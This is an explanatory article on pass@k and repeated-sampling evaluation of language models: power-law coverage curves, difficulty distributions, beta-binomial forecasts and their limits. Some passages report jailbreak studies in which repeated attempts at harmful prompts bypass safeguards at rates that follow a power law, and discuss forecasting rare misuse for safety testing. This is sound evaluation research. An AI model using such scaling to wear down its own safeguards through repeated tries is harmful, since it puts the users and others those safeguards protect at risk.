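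Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5's success rate would level off below 50% however many runs it had, but acknowledged that a curve rising very slowly without a limit would look the same. The later GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on these tiers of the benchmark without repeated attempts, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

For agents, *Multi-step SWE* (2026) measured nine models on 69 long programming tasks, in which the agent keeps building on its own code. A run counts as a success only if it earns full credit at every step, and each agent had four runs per task. The last column below is a calculation from the second:

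| Agent | One run | Four runs | Four runs if every task were equally hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 54% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 35% |

Repeated attempts still help the strongest models, sometimes a lot, but it is unclear whether the gains follow a power law. Four attempts cover only two doublings, which is too few to distinguish one smooth curve from another, and the best recent curve for a reasoning model, GPT-5's, bends away from a power law.

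### The benchmark average is the wrong input

The last column of that table applies 1 − (1 − p)^4 to the single-run rate, which assumes that every task has the same p. For the two Claude models, the result is about twice the true figure. This is the same kind of error as with the average of the three Codex problems.

The error can be large even with two problems. Suppose p is 0.5 for one and 0.01 for the other. Ten attempts solve the first with probability 0.999 and the second with probability 0.096, so the true pass@10 is 0.55. Applying the formula to the mean success rate, 0.255, gives 0.95. The benchmark needs about 230 attempts per problem to reach a true pass@k of 0.95, because the hard problem accounts for almost all of the remaining failures.

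Applying the formula to the mean success rate gives an upper bound on pass@k. Bay and Yearick prove this with Jensen's inequality, which is also why the plug-in estimate is too low. For k of 2 or more, the true value equals this bound only if all the problems are equally hard for the model. Spreading the success rates further apart around the same mean can only widen the gap.

It follows that two models with the same pass@1 can have very different curves. *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can repair security flaws, gave each agent four attempts at 250 tasks:

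| Agent | Tasks solved every time | Sometimes | Never | pass@4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 132 | 66 | 52 | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92 | 92 | 66 | 73.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 44 | 68 | 72.8% |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are within three points of each other at pass@1. GPT-6 Astra gains little from further attempts because it tends to solve a task either every time or never. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is 6.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra at pass@1 but slightly ahead at pass@4. A later attempt can succeed after a failed first one only on tasks that a model solves some of the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has more than twice as many of these as GPT-6 Astra.

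### Exponential for each problem, a power law on average

Differences in difficulty also explain the shape of the long curves, which at first seems inconsistent with how the failure rate falls on a single problem. That rate is (1 − p)^k. Each extra attempt multiplies it by 1 − p, so it falls exponentially and halves at regular intervals. With p = 0.01, it halves every 69 attempts, falling to about a quarter after 138 and one in a thousand after 690.

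The average failure rates that Brown and colleagues measured fall much more slowly. When coverage is high, −log(coverage) is nearly equal to the failure rate (at 90% coverage it is 0.105, against a failure rate of 0.1). Under their formula, the failure rate therefore follows a power law at large k, and each halving requires multiplying the number of samples by a fixed factor. If that factor is four, halving the failure rate reached at 1,000 samples takes 3,000 more samples, and halving it again takes another 12,000.

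Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out the puzzle and solved it. They first plotted the decline for each problem separately, for the Pythia models on MATH and for attacks on several commercial models, and found that it was exponential every time. This is weaker evidence that attempts are independent than it seems, because they computed each problem's curve from its count of successes with the unbiased estimator, which produces a nearly exponential decline for almost any count as long as k is well below n. The repeated sessions that Bay and Yearick analysed are better evidence, because the correlation left after accounting for difficulty was close to zero.

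The answer to the puzzle is that different problems fall at different times. Imagine a benchmark made of three equal groups of problems, with p = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The failure rates are:

| Attempts k | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | Whole benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 100 | under 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
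| 10,000 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

The failure rate within each group drops quickly toward zero once k passes 1/p, where p is the chance that a single attempt solves a problem in that group. Most of the remaining failures then come from the next group, which needs ten times as many attempts because its p is ten times smaller. At any k, the model has almost certainly solved the problems with p well above 1/k and almost certainly failed those with p well below it. The benchmark's failure rate is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k.

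In this example, each tenfold increase in k lowers the failure rate by about 0.3 until the groups run out, so coverage grows almost log-linearly and then stops abruptly. A power law instead requires groups that shrink by a constant factor with each step down in p and never run out. An exponent of 0.28, the value for Pythia-160M, means that the share of problems with p below a small threshold roughly halves each time the threshold falls tenfold.

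### The two theorems

Schaeffer and colleagues formalized this in two theorems. They treat the success rates p of a benchmark's problems as draws from a distribution with density f(p), which describes how concentrated the problems are around each value of p. How the benchmark's overall success rate grows with more samples depends on the shape of f near zero.

The first theorem gives a sufficient condition. If the density near zero behaves like a power of p, then −log(pass@k), and with it the failure rate, falls as a power of k. In symbols, suppose there are positive constants C, b, θ and δ such that

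f(p) = C·p^(b − 1) + O(p^(b − 1 + θ)) for all p between 0 and δ.

Then, for large k,

−log(pass@k) ~ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b).

The O term is a remainder that becomes negligible next to the leading term as p approaches zero, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Here it is just a constant, such as Γ(1) = 1 or Γ(0.5) ≈ 1.77. The exponent b is positive, with the minus sign written separately.

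The second theorem is the converse. If −log(pass@k) ~ A·k^(−b) for some positive A and b, then the density must satisfy

f(p) ~ (A/Γ(b))·p^(b − 1) as p approaches zero.

This direction also requires that no share of the problems have p exactly equal to zero, and that f be continuous near zero, without wild oscillations. Together, the theorems mean that under these conditions, a power law in k and a power law in the density near zero imply each other.

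*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) has a derivation of the first theorem that fits in a few lines. The failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)^k·f(p) over all p from 0 to 1. Change the variable to z = kp, so that (1 − p)^k becomes (1 − z/k)^k, which approaches e^(−z) as k grows. Only moderate values of z now matter, which means values of p around 1/k, and there f(p) is close to C·p^(b − 1) = C·(z/k)^(b − 1). Collecting the powers of k gives

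failure rate ≈ C·k^(−b) · ∫ z^(b − 1)·e^(−z) dz, over z from 0 to infinity,

and that last integral is the definition of Γ(b).

Both theorems concern the limit of large k, when coverage is close to 100%, but much of the data never reaches that range. Pythia-160M had solved only 57% of the MATH problems after 10,000 attempts, where −log(coverage) is 0.56 while the failure rate is still 0.43. The theorems explain very well why the failure rate doesn't fall exponentially, but they explain less well why one formula should fit from a coverage of 0.27% upward.

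Schaeffer and colleagues checked the connection on real data. They fitted a distribution to the success rates of individual problems, calculated the exponent it implied, and compared that with the exponent fitted directly to the curve. The two exponents agreed closely for the Pythia models on MATH but less well for the attacks on commercial models, possibly because sampling in that experiment stopped at the first success on each prompt.

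### Three benchmarks with the same pass@1

If p is uniform on (0, 1), the failure rate after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which is exactly 1/(k + 1). It is a half after one attempt, a tenth after nine and a hundredth after 99. The density is constant near zero, so b = 1, and halving the failure rate takes about twice as many samples.

Easier problems tend to be solved first, so the ones that remain are harder. If a problem is still unsolved after k attempts, the next attempt succeeds with probability 1/(k + 2). That is a half for the first attempt, a third for the second, and about 1% for the hundredth.

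A Beta distribution is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density near zero is proportional to p^(α − 1), so the first parameter is the exponent of the power law. The second affects only the constant in front:

failure rate ~ (Γ(α + β)/Γ(β))·k^(−α).

Halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/α) times the samples, as Bay and Yearick note. With α = 0.5 that is four times. The next table gives the failure rate for three imaginary benchmarks, all of which have a pass@1 of 50%:

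| Attempts k | Every problem has p = 0.5 | p uniform on (0, 1) | p follows Beta(0.5, 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.200 | 0.273 |
| 16 | 0.00002 | 0.059 | 0.140 |
| 64 | practically 0 | 0.015 | 0.070 |

In the last column, each fourfold increase in k roughly halves the failure rate, consistent with the formula. Real models often have even lower exponents. With the exponents fitted to the Pythia models on MATH, halving −log(coverage) takes about 36 times as many samples for Pythia-70M and 6.5 times as many for Pythia-12B.

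### When no power law appears

The power law disappears if the benchmark has too few problems near p = 0. If every problem has the same p, the average failure rate falls exponentially, just as it does for each problem. The decay also eventually becomes exponential if the lowest success rate is above zero. Schaeffer and colleagues show this for two distributions of p between positive limits, one uniform and one with density proportional to 1/p. In both cases the failure rate eventually falls as (1 − a)^k/k, where a is the lower limit.

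The failure rate can fall faster than any power of k even if p has no positive minimum. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that this happens if the density of p thins out quickly enough towards zero, for example like exp(−1/p), because there are then too few problems with very small p to slow the decline to a power law. The paper presents this and the power law as the only two cases, but a benchmark on which some problems have p = 0 fits neither.

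Schaeffer and colleagues found a real example in jailbreaking data from Hughes and colleagues, who had tried each of 159 harmful prompts up to 10,000 times. For several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, −log of the average success rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts, with exponents between 0.256 and 0.492. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it fell faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every prompt for that model within the sampling limit, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the rise in the average success rate.

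A benchmark is finite, so it has a hardest problem that the model can still solve. Once k is well past 1/p for that problem, the rest of the decline in the failure rate is exponential. This happens early in the GSM8K samples that Singh and Singh analysed. One of the 127 problems had 13 correct samples in 10,000, and all the others had success rates above 0.2. After about 50 attempts, practically all of the remaining failure comes from that one problem, so the benchmark's curve is an exponential with p = 0.0013. A power law at best describes the middle of the curve, and only if the benchmark's problems span a wide range of difficulty.

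The theorems don't explain why a benchmark would have the mixture of problem difficulties that produces a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately spread the difficulty of their problems, and that researchers are more likely to write about curves that follow a neat law. If the second conjecture is right, published results may make the power law look more general than it is.

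Multi-step problems are another possible source of the power law. In a footnote, Epoch AI considers a model that must get several steps right, each with probability one half, so that a ten-step problem has p = 1/1,024. If four-fifths of the problems need more than one step, four-fifths of those need more than two, and so on, then the share of problems with p below x is roughly x^0.32. This gives a power law with an exponent close to the fitted ones. This is a toy model, but long tasks have a somewhat similar structure. In *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps and completed 18.5% of the runs.

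### Problems that no sample solves

If a share π₀ of the problems have p = 0, coverage cannot exceed 1 − π₀, and Bay and Yearick prove that it converges to that limit. The failure rate is π₀ plus a term that shrinks with k, so it levels off instead of continuing to fall as a power law. GPT-5's curve on FrontierMath has this shape, although many problems with tiny but nonzero success rates would also produce it.

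In principle, p is never zero at temperatures above zero, but in practice the sampling settings rule out many texts. On CodeContests, Brown and colleagues used a common setting that keeps only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a combined probability of 95%, and cut programs off at 1,024 tokens. On MiniF2F-MATH, the limit was 200 tokens. If the shortest proof of a theorem needs 300 tokens, p is zero for any model under that limit.

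Errors in the benchmark can also make a problem look impossible. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on only one of the 128 GSM8K problems, which asks for a man's average loss per horse race. The correct answer is $3.50, but the answer key has $3. When Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, some of those solutions failed for 35 of 122 problems. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a June 2026 revision corrected 123 problems in FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, the part of the benchmark that GPT-5 had attempted 32 times. Some of the problems GPT-5 never solved may have had wrong answer keys, though not every correction necessarily changed an answer.

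Even with a perfect benchmark, finite sampling can't distinguish p = 0 from a very small p. The chance of seeing no correct sample in n attempts is (1 − p)^n, which is close to 1 whenever p is much smaller than 1/n. With 95% confidence, n straight failures rule out success rates above about 3/n, but not lower ones. After 10,000 failures, p could still be as high as about 0.0003. A problem with p = 0.0001 has a 37% chance of remaining unsolved after 10,000 attempts, but 100,000 attempts would almost certainly solve it.

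Epoch AI ran into this limit when it gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten problems that the model had failed in all 32 earlier runs. GPT-5 solved none of them. For any one problem, 132 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 2%. A ten-step problem from the footnote, with p = 1/1,024, would go unsolved in 132 runs 88% of the time, although 709 runs would give an even chance of solving it. Together, the ten results are stronger evidence, and they make it unlikely that GPT-5 would have solved most of its unsolved problems in another hundred runs. But Epoch AI chose the ten from problems that no other model had solved either, so they were probably harder than GPT-5's typical failures.

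A task that one model almost never solves can be solvable by another. In CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved in four attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon each solved between 193 and 198 of the 250 tasks, and together they solved 226. The overlap was larger on FrontierMath. Of the 165 problems that any run had solved by October 2025, 140 had been solved in at least two of the six collections of runs that Epoch AI compared.

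New models have reduced the set of unsolved problems much faster than repeated attempts by old ones. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part, originally had 48 problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that all earlier runs of all models had together solved 13 of them, and that GPT-5.2 Pro solved four more in a single run. The total was 20 by the time Epoch AI had tested GPT-5.4. The June 2026 revision then corrected 12 problems and removed seven. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, according to the Chinese news story *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026).

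## Forecasting pass@k beyond the samples drawn

Measuring pass@10,000 directly on a benchmark of 128 problems takes at least 1.28 million samples. Few evaluators can draw that many, so they draw fewer and forecast the rest of the curve. Large k matters because deployed models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, so even an outcome with a probability of one in 10,000 happens constantly. The chance of getting past a model's safeguards also tends to rise along a similar curve with repeated attempts, so safety testers use the same kind of forecast.

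Forecasts also help with training. Kazdan and colleagues point out that when developers train a model on hard problems by rewarding correct answers, each batch of attempts must be large enough to contain some successes.

All the methods below forecast how one model will perform with more attempts. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) instead forecast a larger model's accuracy from smaller models. They give the smaller models partial solutions so that their scores rise above zero.

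### Extending a straight line

The simplest forecast takes three steps:

1. Draw n samples of each problem and estimate pass@k without bias for every k from 1 to n.
2. Plot the results on logarithmic scales and fit a straight line by least squares.
3. Extend the line to the k of interest.

The forecast depends heavily on which function of pass@k is assumed to be linear in log k. Schaeffer and colleagues use the exponentiated power law, −log(pass@k) = a·k^(−b). Taking logarithms again gives log(−log(pass@k)) = log a − b·log k, which is a straight line in log k. Kazdan and colleagues instead write the standard regression as a line relating log(pass@k) to log k. This makes pass@k a power of k, which grows without limit when the exponent is positive, so the forecast eventually exceeds 100%.

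An invented benchmark shows the difference. For 90% of its problems, the success rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 10% follow a Beta(0.2, 1) distribution, which includes many very hard problems (a quarter of them have p below 0.001). Both lines below run through the exact values at k = 1 and k = 10, so sampling noise plays no part:

| Attempts k | True pass@k | Line for log(pass@k) | Line for log(−log(pass@k)) |
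| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 46.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| 10 | 86.1% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| 100 | 95.5% | 159% | 97.1% |
| 1,000 | 97.6% | 293% | 99.4% |

The exponentiated power law at least predicts possible values, but it is too optimistic. At k = 1,000, it predicts that 0.6% of the problems remain unsolved, while the true figure is 2.4%. Most of the improvement between one and ten attempts comes from ordinary problems. Later improvement depends on the very hard ones, which barely affect the part of the curve used for the fit.

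Kazdan and colleagues describe this flaw in general terms. If the failure rate is the sum of a large term that falls quickly and a small term that falls slowly, a fit at small k captures the fast-falling term, but the slow-falling term determines the failure rate at large k. They also object that ordinary least squares assumes independent errors with equal variance, which estimates from a single set of samples don't have.

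### Fitting the distribution of difficulty

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed forecasting pass@k from the success rates of individual problems. If f(p) is the density of those rates, the failure rate at any k is the integral of (1 − p)^k · f(p) over p from 0 to 1. The forecast therefore requires estimating f, especially near p = 0.

The unsolved problems are the main obstacle, because we can't tell from an observed success rate of zero how small p is. A rate of exactly zero also makes the usual method of fitting a Beta distribution fail, because the Beta density at zero is usually either zero or infinite.

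Their solution is to group the rates into bins:

1. Compute the observed success rate c/n for each problem.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins on a logarithmic scale, with all the unsolved problems in the lowest bin.
3. Count the problems in each bin.
4. Choose the Beta distribution whose probabilities for the bins make those counts most likely.
5. Put the fitted density into the integral.

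They added a maximum success rate to the Beta distribution as a third parameter, because on many of their benchmarks no problem had a p above 0.1 or even 0.01. They also used the Kumaraswamy distribution, which is similar and behaves the same way near zero.

To test the approach, Schaeffer and colleagues generated artificial data with a known power-law exponent and tried to recover that exponent from small subsets. The relative error was about ten times smaller than with regression, which needed 100 to 10,000 times as many samples to do equally well. However, an accurate estimate of the exponent doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of pass@k.

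When Kazdan and colleagues used the binned fit to forecast pass@k itself, the forecasts were consistently too low at large k. They traced the error to the binning, which makes the fitted distribution too heavy near zero. They showed this with 10,000 artificial problems whose success rates were uniform between 0 and 1. The fitted distribution should have been flat, but it rose as the success rate approached zero. The method also treats the observed success rate c/n as the true rate p. A problem with p = 0.005 has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 samples, and it would then be put in the same bin as the impossible problems.

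### The beta-binomial likelihood

Kazdan and colleagues keep the Beta distribution but fit it to the counts directly. They assume that each problem's p comes from a Beta(α, β) distribution and that its count of correct samples is then binomial. Averaging the binomial probability over all values of p gives

probability of c correct samples out of n = C(n, c) · B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β),

where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y) is the beta function. A count of zero now causes no trouble, because the formula gives it an ordinary positive probability that accounts for every p that could have produced it. The fit multiplies these probabilities together over all the problems and finds the α and β that make the product largest. Problems can have different values of n.

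The forecast then has a closed form:

failure rate at k = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) = β/(α + β) · (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) · … · (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt at a problem fails when all the earlier ones have failed.

### Spending more samples on the hardest problems

At k = 1,000 it makes no practical difference whether a problem has p = 0.25 or p = 0.75, because the model will almost certainly solve it either way. Kazdan and colleagues therefore stop sampling easy problems early. Their rule for choosing where the next sample goes is short:

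1. Find the problems with the fewest successes so far.
2. Among those, choose the one with the fewest attempts, breaking ties at random.
3. Draw one sample of it and update the counts.

They repeat this until the budget runs out. A problem with p = 0.5 gets its first success after about two attempts, then gets no more attempts until every other problem has a success too. A problem with p = 0.001 needs about 1,000 attempts for its first success, so it uses far more of the budget.

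A calculation supports the general idea. Suppose the evaluator already knew every p and wanted to estimate pass@k with the plug-in formula. With a large budget, the allocation that minimises the variance gives each problem samples in proportion to

√( p · (1 − p)^(2k − 1) ).

This is largest at p = 1/(2k). For k = 1,000, the ideal allocation gives a problem with p = 0.0005 about 3,000 times as many samples as one with p = 0.01. The proof doesn't cover the beta-binomial fit, and Kazdan and colleagues only conjecture that the benefit carries over to it.

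Using earlier results to decide where to sample doesn't distort the beta-binomial likelihood, though it would bias many estimators. Suppose sampling on a problem stops at its first success, on attempt m. That sequence has probability p(1 − p)^(m − 1), and the binomial probability of one success in m attempts is m times as large. The factor m doesn't depend on p, so both formulas lead to the same α and β.

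The rule handles impossible problems less well. If one problem has p = 0, it eventually takes every remaining sample, and the others stay at one success each. Kazdan and colleagues prove that their fit converges as the budget grows, but the proof assumes that every p is strictly between 0 and 1. In one simulation where half of the problems had p = 0.3 and half were impossible, dynamic sampling still did much better than equal sampling, because it used its budget to test whether the unsolved problems were impossible or merely hard.

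### How well the forecasts did

For the main test, Kazdan and colleagues used existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem on MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for testing safeguards. Each set had 100 to 200 problems, and they tested three to six models on each. They gave every method a small part of the data and compared its forecasts, for k from 10 to 1,000, with the values computed from all 10,000 attempts. In the main comparison, each method got 10,000 samples across all problems, or about 78 per problem on a set of 128.

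The beta-binomial fit with dynamic sampling came closest to the true curves across the models and datasets. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. Regression did badly and often forecast success rates above 100%, which Kazdan and colleagues capped at 100% before scoring.

Regression does poorly partly because the version Kazdan and colleagues describe can predict success rates above 100%. The exponentiated power law can't, so a comparison with it would have been more informative. The main comparison also changes two things at once, because the beta-binomial fit used dynamically allocated samples while the other methods used the same number for each problem. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that on their real datasets they could hardly separate the benefit of dynamic sampling from that of the better fit.

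Their simulations do separate them. In one, 64 problems had success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the total budget was 256 samples, or four per problem on average. The table gives the typical error in the forecast of pass@1,000, in percentage points (the square root of the mean squared error they report):

| Fit | Equal samples | Dynamic sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binned Beta | 17 | 5 |
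| Beta-binomial | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the likelihood. Dynamic sampling greatly helps the binned fit, but for the beta-binomial fit, the 95% intervals of the errors with and without it overlap. Dynamic sampling helps most when a benchmark has many easy problems and a few very hard ones. If nearly all the problems are hard, it spreads the samples almost equally. The simulation also favors the beta-binomial fit, because the uniform distribution it uses is a Beta distribution, which is exactly the shape the fit assumes.

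### Forecasting the worst of many queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* applies a related idea to the number of different queries. The researchers wanted to predict the highest probability of unwanted behaviour for any single query in a set far larger than they could test. They estimated the probability for each query in a small evaluation set and kept the ten highest values. They then converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), because extreme-value theory (the statistics of maxima) suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst query in a larger set.

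When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this worst-query test, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal distribution fitted to all the queries. An error of up to tenfold is large, but a developer may still be able to use the forecast to judge whether a problem is likely to appear after release. The method's obvious weaknesses are that it relies on only ten queries and assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the evaluators did.

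### Why no method can be unbiased

All these forecasts make an assumption about the problems that n samples can't confirm. The simplest case has n = 1 and k = 2. An evaluator draws one sample of a problem and wants to estimate the chance that two samples both fail, which is (1 − p)². Any estimator has to give some number u if the sample is wrong and some number v if it is right. Its expected value is

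u(1 − p) + vp,

a straight line in p. But (1 − p)² is a curve, and no straight line matches a curve at every p.

The same is true for larger n, because the expected value of any estimate is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while the failure rate at k has degree k. A forecaster can still be right about a particular benchmark, but only by assuming something about which values of p occur in it.

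### More problems don't help

Singh and Singh prove that a larger benchmark cannot, in general, make up for a small n. They treat the problems as random draws and suppose that the evaluator has infinitely many of them, with n samples of each. The evaluator then knows exactly what share of the problems has each number of correct samples from 0 to n. Those shares determine the averages of p, p², ..., p^n over the problems, and nothing more. The failure rate at k depends on averages up to p^k, so the shares don't generally determine it when k is greater than n.

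A small case makes this concrete. Take one benchmark whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another in which half of the problems have p = 0.211 and half have p = 0.789. With three samples per problem, both give the same result. A quarter of the problems have no correct samples, a quarter have one, a quarter have two and a quarter have three. Beyond three attempts, the benchmarks come apart:

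| Attempts k | Failure rate, p spread evenly | Failure rate, two values of p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.00000000002 |

No one could distinguish these benchmarks using three samples per problem, even with a billion problems. Singh and Singh constructed the same kind of pair for n = 64, where the failure rate follows a power law on one benchmark and eventually falls exponentially on the other. They also found pairs with the same counts but different power-law exponents, so n samples per problem aren't enough to determine the exponent either.

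The theorem has exceptions. If the evaluator has infinitely many problems and each has either 0 or n correct samples, then every p must be 0 or 1, and the failure rate is the same at every k.

To see how much this matters in practice, Singh and Singh used the 10,000-attempt records that Brown and colleagues published. They treated each problem's observed success rate as exact and calculated the shares that an infinite benchmark with the same mix of problems would produce. They then found the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 that were compatible with those shares:

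| Problems and model | Failure rate at k = 1,000 | Compatible range, n = 16 | Highest ÷ lowest, n = 16 | Compatible range, n = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.067 | 0.0009–0.168 | 183 | 0.066–0.068 |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.031 | 0.00003–0.076 | 2,612 | 0.031–0.032 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.0021 | 0.0021–0.0048 | 2.2 | 0.0021 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.713 | 0.503–0.775 | 1.5 | 0.713 |

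With 16 samples per problem, the larger model's failure rate on MATH could be anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%. With 64 samples, the ranges become very narrow, but a real evaluation wouldn't achieve this because the calculation assumes that the shares are known exactly, and a benchmark of 130 problems gives them only to within a few percentage points. The calculation is also so sensitive to small errors that ordinary 16-digit arithmetic couldn't carry it out for n = 64.

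### A simple bound

One bound needs nothing except the failure rate at n. For k of at least n,

(failure rate at n)^(k/n) ≤ failure rate at k ≤ failure rate at n.

The upper limit holds because extra attempts never make a problem less likely to be solved. For the lower limit, let x = (1 − p)^n be the chance that n attempts at a problem all fail. The chance that k attempts all fail is then x^(k/n). This function is convex in x, so by Jensen's inequality its average over problems is at least (average of x)^(k/n).

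Suppose 20% of the problems remain unsolved at n = 16. The limits are:

| Attempts k | Lowest possible failure rate | Highest possible failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 4% | 20% |
| 64 | 0.16% | 20% |
| 160 | 0.00001% | 20% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 20% |

A benchmark could reach either limit. The failure rate is lowest if the model has the same chance of solving every problem on each attempt, p = 0.096, because then it will solve any of them with enough attempts. The failure rate stays at 20% if a fifth of the problems are impossible and the model always solves the rest. Pass@32 could therefore be anywhere between 80% and 96%, even though this only doubles the attempts from 16 to 32.

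The table assumes that the 20% is exact. If it came from 20 unsolved problems out of 100, a 95% interval for the true failure rate at n = 16 runs from about 12.7% to 29.2%. Singh and Singh apply the lower bound to the bottom of that interval and the upper bound to the top, which gives a range of 1.6% to 29.2% for the failure rate at k = 32. The 95% guarantee holds for any distribution of difficulty, provided that the problems are drawn at random from the population of interest. The range is too wide to be a useful forecast, but it shows how much any narrower forecast depends on assumptions.

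### How far to trust a forecast

Singh and Singh also fitted the beta-binomial model to their four cases, using the shares for n = 64. For this comparison they smoothed the success rates, so that a problem with no successes in 10,000 attempts didn't count as impossible:

| Problems and model | Failure rate at k = 1,000 (95% interval) | Beta-binomial forecast | Error in pass@1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
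| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.066 (0.060–0.071) | 0.087 | 2.2 points too low |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.030 (0.027–0.034) | 0.043 | 1.3 points too low |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.0021 (0.0009–0.0038) | 0.00001 | 0.2 points too high |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.681 (0.670–0.691) | 0.723 | 4.2 points too low |

On GSM8K, the forecast understates the failure rate by a factor of at least 85, measured against the bottom of the interval. The cause is the single very hard problem, with p = 0.0013. A Beta distribution has only two parameters, so if it fits the 126 easier problems, it can't also put a small isolated group near zero.

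The two papers measure forecast error differently, so these results do not refute Kazdan and colleagues. Kazdan and colleagues use the squared error in pass@k, which makes the GSM8K forecast the best of the four, because it is off by only 0.2 percentage points. Singh and Singh use the ratio between the forecast and true failure rates, which makes the same forecast by far the worst. Which measure to use depends on the purpose. Any of these forecasts is good enough for estimating roughly what share of a benchmark a model can solve in 1,000 attempts. But forecasting a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 when the true rate is about 2 in 1,000 would badly mislead someone who cares about the few remaining failures.

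The evidence on both sides is narrow, and both papers draw on the same 2024 samples from old models. Singh and Singh chose their four cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't show how often forecasts fail. They also fitted the beta-binomial to equal numbers of samples per problem instead of using dynamic sampling. Dynamic sampling would have measured the hard GSM8K problem much better, but the fit would still have had to describe all 127 problems with one Beta distribution. Kazdan and colleagues accept that if a benchmark's success rates don't follow a Beta distribution, the forecast may miss the true value even with unlimited samples. They also note that their tests stop several orders of magnitude short of the k for which AI companies need forecasts, and that they can't measure success rates below about 1 in 10,000 from their records.

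The beta-binomial fit is still the best-tested method for forecasting coverage at about ten times the number of samples drawn. Its forecasts belong in a separate column from direct measurements, with the assumed distribution stated. An evaluator with 64 samples per problem can fit the model to 16 of them and compare its forecast of pass@64 with the direct estimate. A poor match is a good reason to discard the forecast for k = 1,000, but a close match is weaker evidence in its favor. A problem with a per-sample success rate of 0.001 will usually go unsolved in all 64 samples, and the failure rate at k = 1,000 depends on such problems.

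## Lucky guesses, reliability and other scores for repeated attempts

Pass@k requires only one correct attempt, so a lucky guess earns the same credit as a sound solution. At large k, a problem that a model solves once in a hundred attempts counts about as much as one it solves every time.

### Guessing

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right with probability p = 0.25, so pass@10 is 1 − 0.75^10 = 0.94. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Guessing at random among these 1,000 numbers gives a pass@1,000 of 1 − 0.999^1,000 = 0.63, or about 19 of the year's 30 problems. A model that can rule out most of the numbers scores higher.

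*Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems. The correct answers in one set of probability problems take only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, reached a pass@k of 100% on this set with 8,192 attempts per problem. Picking among the 30 values at random would reach 97% with just 100 attempts. Random guessing would therefore produce the same score as the model, though this doesn't prove that the model was guessing. This weakness of pass@k is one objection raised in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems.

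Random guessing almost never finds a formal proof. If a proof takes 20 steps and each step has ten plausible options, choosing at random succeeds once in 10^20 attempts. Even a billion attempts would have only a one in 100 billion chance of finding the proof.

For tasks with short answers, evaluators can calculate what blind guessing would score at the same k and report it next to the model's score. They can also grade the reasoning. Dragoi and colleagues mention a variant called CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. This requires somebody to judge the reasoning.

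### When every attempt has to succeed

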